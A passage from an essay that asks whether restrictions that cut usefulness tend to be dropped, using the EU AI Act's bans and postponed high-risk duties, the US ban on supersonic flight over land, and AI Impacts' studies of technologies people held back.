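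The reason may simply be that a long pause would threaten Anthropic's whole business, whereas the military limits threatened part of it. The selection route worked inside the Pentagon, where suppliers that accepted its terms replaced the one that refused, but it did not work on the company as a whole. On 19 November 2026, with the designation still in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest sum any company has raised in this way.

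## Limits set by law, in AI and in aviation

Google ended its pledge on weapons by editing a web page, which no company can do to a law. To hold for every restriction, the usefulness argument must hold for laws too. The European Union's AI Act is a good test, because in July 2026 legislators kept some of its limits and postponed others. A second test is the United States' 1973 ban on civil aircraft flying faster than sound over land, which the government is now trying to end.

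### What changes when a limit is law

The argument's second premise is that someone who can drop the restriction gains by dropping it. This is true of a company that has only made a promise, but a company bound by a law can only break it or lobby against it, and the legislators who can repeal the law don't collect the company's profits.

Breaking the law pays only if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. For the practices that the AI Act bans, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025). Suppose a company with revenue of €1 billion could earn an extra €5 million a year from a banned product. Its maximum fine is €70 million. If it has a 10% chance each year of paying that fine, its expected loss is €7 million a year, so obeying is more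 profitable. At a 5% chance, the expected loss falls to €3.5 million, and obeying no longer pays. How much a law reduces the gain from dropping a limit therefore depends on enforcement.

A law also changes how the third premise applies, that those who drop the restriction gain an advantage over those who keep it. A company can get ahead of its rivals by dropping a voluntary limit that they keep. Repealing a law frees all the companies at once, so a company that lobbies for repeal pays for a benefit its rivals will share. That weakens the motive to lobby, though companies can share the cost through a trade association, and a company whose whole product is illegal may be willing to pay alone.

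People still want to be rid of the limit. When applied to laws, the premise that no opposing force lasts therefore implies that all legislators and regulators would eventually have to give way.

### What the EU kept and what it put off

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans, in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025, as Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The original eight include bans on employers and schools using AI to detect people's emotions, and on anyone building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet.

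Some of the bans have exceptions where the practice is most useful. Police may not use cameras and AI to identify people in public in real time, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. Employers may still use AI to detect emotions for medical or safety reasons. Usefulness pressure may well have shaped these bans during drafting, but the scoring rule doesn't cover that period because it applies only once a limit begins.

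The Act classes other uses as "high-risk" and allows them only if developers meet duties such as managing the risks, keeping records and making human oversight possible. (The last of these is the legal requirement that Mitchell and colleagues cite.) The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

An amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days before the first of those dates. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The duties for AI in products now begin on 2 August 2028.

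The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains why the legislators did not keep the original date. The technical standards that tell developers in detail how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the system. This made the burden "heavier than expected", and the legislators thought keeping the date was not worth the extra expense. They also wrote that they did not want to reduce the level of protection.

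The delay, however, reduces protection even after the new dates, because a later start exempts more systems. If a company has already sold one unit of a high-risk system when the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The bans and the high-risk duties affect a bank's lending software differently. One ban stops the bank from using unrelated personal data, such as behaviour on social networks, to predict whether someone will repay a loan. This may make its predictions slightly worse, but the bank can still use income and repayment history. The high-risk duties apply to the whole lending system, whatever data it uses, so the bank or its supplier has to document and test all of it. A ban is the heavier burden for a company whose only product detects emotions at work, but far more companies sell or use high-risk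 systems than want to do anything on the banned list.

Even before the delay, legislators evidently expected the high-risk duties to take companies much more work than the bans. When they set the original timetable in 2024, they allowed six months to comply with the bans and two or three years for the high-risk duties.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Change in July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
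| Eight bans | 2 February 2025 | none, and two more bans added | kept |
| Duty to train staff | 2 February 2025 | softened | weakened |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | start moved to 2 December 2027 | weakened, on paper |
| High-risk duties, AI in products | 2 August 2027 | start moved to 2 August 2028 | weakened, on paper |

The pattern fits the statistical reading, on which restrictions that reduce usefulness more fall sooner. But there is another explanation for it. A company can obey a ban by not doing something, and needs no technical standard for that. The duties may have slipped because the standards were late, and they might have slipped even if they had been cheap to meet. (Late standards also make compliance more expensive, so the two explanations overlap.)

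The European Commission's first proposal would have helped to show whether missing standards or the burden of complying was behind the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission could have started the duties early by deciding that adequate standards or guidance existed. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply, and AI in products would have had a year. The final law sets fixed dates instead. If the standards are ready in 2027 and legislators postpone the duties again, the burden of complying will be the more likely cause.

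The duty to train staff is a cleaner comparison, although it is only loosely a restriction on AI. It took effect on the same day as the bans and had been in force for almost 18 months when legislators softened it. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators' main reasons were that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones, not that standards were late.

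### Two new bans and the first day of enforcement

The Omnibus relaxed the duties, but it also added bans on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

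Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times. If usefulness means whatever users want, the first new ban removes a great deal of it. Legislators plainly gave that loss no weight, because the users' gain was the harm they wanted to prevent. They limited the ban's effect on everyone else. A general-purpose image generator is still legal if its developer has taken reasonable precautions against this use, and cartoons, medical images and pictures made with the person's consent are exempt.

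A law in force may still have little effect. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had appointed only temporary ones. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a fine may be close to zero for an anonymous website outside the EU.

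It is probably higher for large companies, which have offices and revenue in Europe. On the first day, the Commission used its powers under another law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. The law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about precautions. That may hide the apps from most people, even if determined users still find them. One day is too soon to judge the new bans. If the same nine sites are still easy to reach in December 2027, "weakened" will be the right label even if the text of the law hasn't changed.

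Some laws restrain people without any enforcement. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes how the English went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Investors avoided a business they thought was illegal. A bank might do the same, but the owner of an undressing website probably would not.

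### Fifty years without supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, so a single flight across the United States could startle millions of people. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 to stop a supersonic airliner that Boeing was building with government money. Congress cut off the funds in 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, banned civil supersonic flight over land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) adds that opinion surveys had shown public concern about the noise.

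New York and Los Angeles are about 4,000 kilometres apart. An ordinary jet cruising at 850 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 4 hours 40 minutes. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde's cruising speed, the flight would take a little under two hours. The ban has therefore lengthened each passenger's flight on that route by up to roughly 2 hours 50 minutes, if an airline would have been willing to fly it at supersonic speed.

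It is much less clear how much money the ban cost aviation. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) blames it for stalling a new generation of supersonic airliners. But Congress had given up on the American supersonic airliner before the ban existed. Concorde could fly supersonically over the ocean, yet British Airways and Air France were the only airlines to operate it commercially, and they stopped in 2003. Popular Science notes that supersonic flight still has economic and environmental drawbacks. However, the ban closed the large American domestic market to supersonic airliners, and access to that market might have made them cheaper to build and run.

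That last possibility matters for the usefulness argument because it means a ban on a whole technology can reduce the pressure to lift it, at least for a few decades. Fewer routes meant fewer reasons to develop supersonic aircraft, and after Concorde retired, nobody had an airliner that the ban was keeping out of American airspace. The pressure to remove Gwern's reviewer, by contrast, grows every year, because the reviewer becomes a worse bottleneck as the machine gets faster.

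The pressure to lift the ban did return, and in 2018 Congress told the FAA to modernize its supersonic rules. The FAA can also authorize individual test flights as exceptions to the ban, and in 2024 it did so for Boom Supersonic, a company developing a new airliner. In February 2025 Boom's test aircraft flew faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, which provided some of the best evidence for ending the ban. The technique depends on warmer air near the ground, where sound travels faster. This bends the shock wave upward, and if the aircraft isn't too fast, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground.

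In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to "repeal the prohibition on supersonic overland flight" (quoted in Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA did not propose a repeal until 2 July 2026. It took comments until 17 August and aims to finish the rules by the middle of 2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill with the same purpose in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

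The ban therefore remains in force until the FAA adopts a final rule or Congress changes the law. Even a president who wanted to end it could not do so in six months, because US agencies must first propose a new rule and consider objections.

### Why this case needs a deadline

Under the FAA's proposal, an airline could fly faster than sound over land only if it showed that the boom on the ground would stay within 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra pressure. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times as strong. The shock wave turns back before reaching the ground only if the aircraft flies slower than sound travels near the ground, about 1,225 kilometres an hour in calm air. At that speed, New York to Los Angeles takes about 3 hours 15 minutes. Airlines flying this way would recover roughly half the time they have lost because of the ban.

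Under the scoring rule, the ban counts as "kept" for now and will count as "replaced" if the proposal becomes final. It is uncertain whether the proposal would protect people on the ground as well as the ban does. Popular Science objects that the FAA made its proposal before anyone had tested how communities respond to the new aircraft.

The FAA's reasons are mixed too. *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency called the ban "outdated" and "unnecessary" because pilots can now keep the boom off the ground, and that it also cited growing interest in supersonic flight. That interest is usefulness pressure, but the other reason is that the restriction is no longer needed. The FAA acknowledged in 1973 that the rule might change as the technology advanced.

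Suppose someone had predicted in 1973 that the ban would eventually end because it blocked something useful. For the next fifty years, a critic could have cited the ban as a counterexample, and a believer could have replied that it hadn't ended yet. If the FAA keeps to its schedule, the ban will end after about 54 years and the believer will claim to have been right. The same prediction with a deadline of ten, 25 or even fifty years would have been wrong.

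The ban would have protected a couple who bought a house between New York and Los Angeles in 1973, at the age of thirty, from sonic booms until their eighties. One removal in 54 years is a hazard rate of just under 0.02 a year, but a single law picked because it lasted is no evidence of how long laws usually last.

### Other technologies that people held back

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a much longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and gene drives. She calls these examples guesses. She also thinks that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as "arbitrarily intense", so that economic incentives look unstoppable and a regulation that can't last forever looks worthless. She admits that this diagnosis may be unfair, but it describes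 how someone could mistakenly infer "this limit will fall" from "there is pressure to drop this limit".

Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects attempts to slow AI research by regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. One of her examples is a good counterexample. From the 1970s until the 2000s, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban stopped research meant to prevent a disease, though like other limits it eventually ended.

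AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, has studied three cases in more detail. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries which resisted nuclear power gave up $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Italy banned nuclear power. The United States allowed it, but safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed uncompetitive in many places. The supersonic ban may have worked the same way.

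Another of the three cases is the challenge trial, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that using these trials against covid would have been worth $1–10 trillion, but no one ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The ethics boards that review medical research can expect blame if they approve a trial and someone dies, but little credit if it saves lives. The boards can drop the restriction but gain nothing by doing so. A law or a regulator undermines the argument's second premise in the same way, by leaving the decision to people who don't gain from dropping the restriction.

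These cases show that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but not how often they do it. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found the cases by brainstorming, asking other people, searching related writing and picking promising examples of restraint. A similar search for failed restrictions would also have found plenty. Maas points to a bias in the other direction, since a technology that nobody built is easy to forget, and historians may wrongly conclude that it would never have worked.

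AI Impacts' more serious doubt about its own cases is whether anyone who could have acted was really tempted. Earlier covid vaccines would have been worth trillions of dollars, but most of that value would have gone to the public in saved lives and reopened businesses. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses either way. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the gains from AI more easily, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that companies agree. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything. AI companies can sell each version as they go.

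Larger gains are a problem for laws that rely on fines. The company with revenue of €1 billion faced a maximum fine of €70 million. If a banned product would earn it €300 million a year, it could pay the maximum every year and still profit. A regulator can solve this by ordering the company to withdraw the product, as the AI Act allows, because the company then loses the gain. But that works only if the regulator notices the violation. AI Impacts points out that an illegal nuclear plant would be obvious early in its construction, while a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one updating a search engine.
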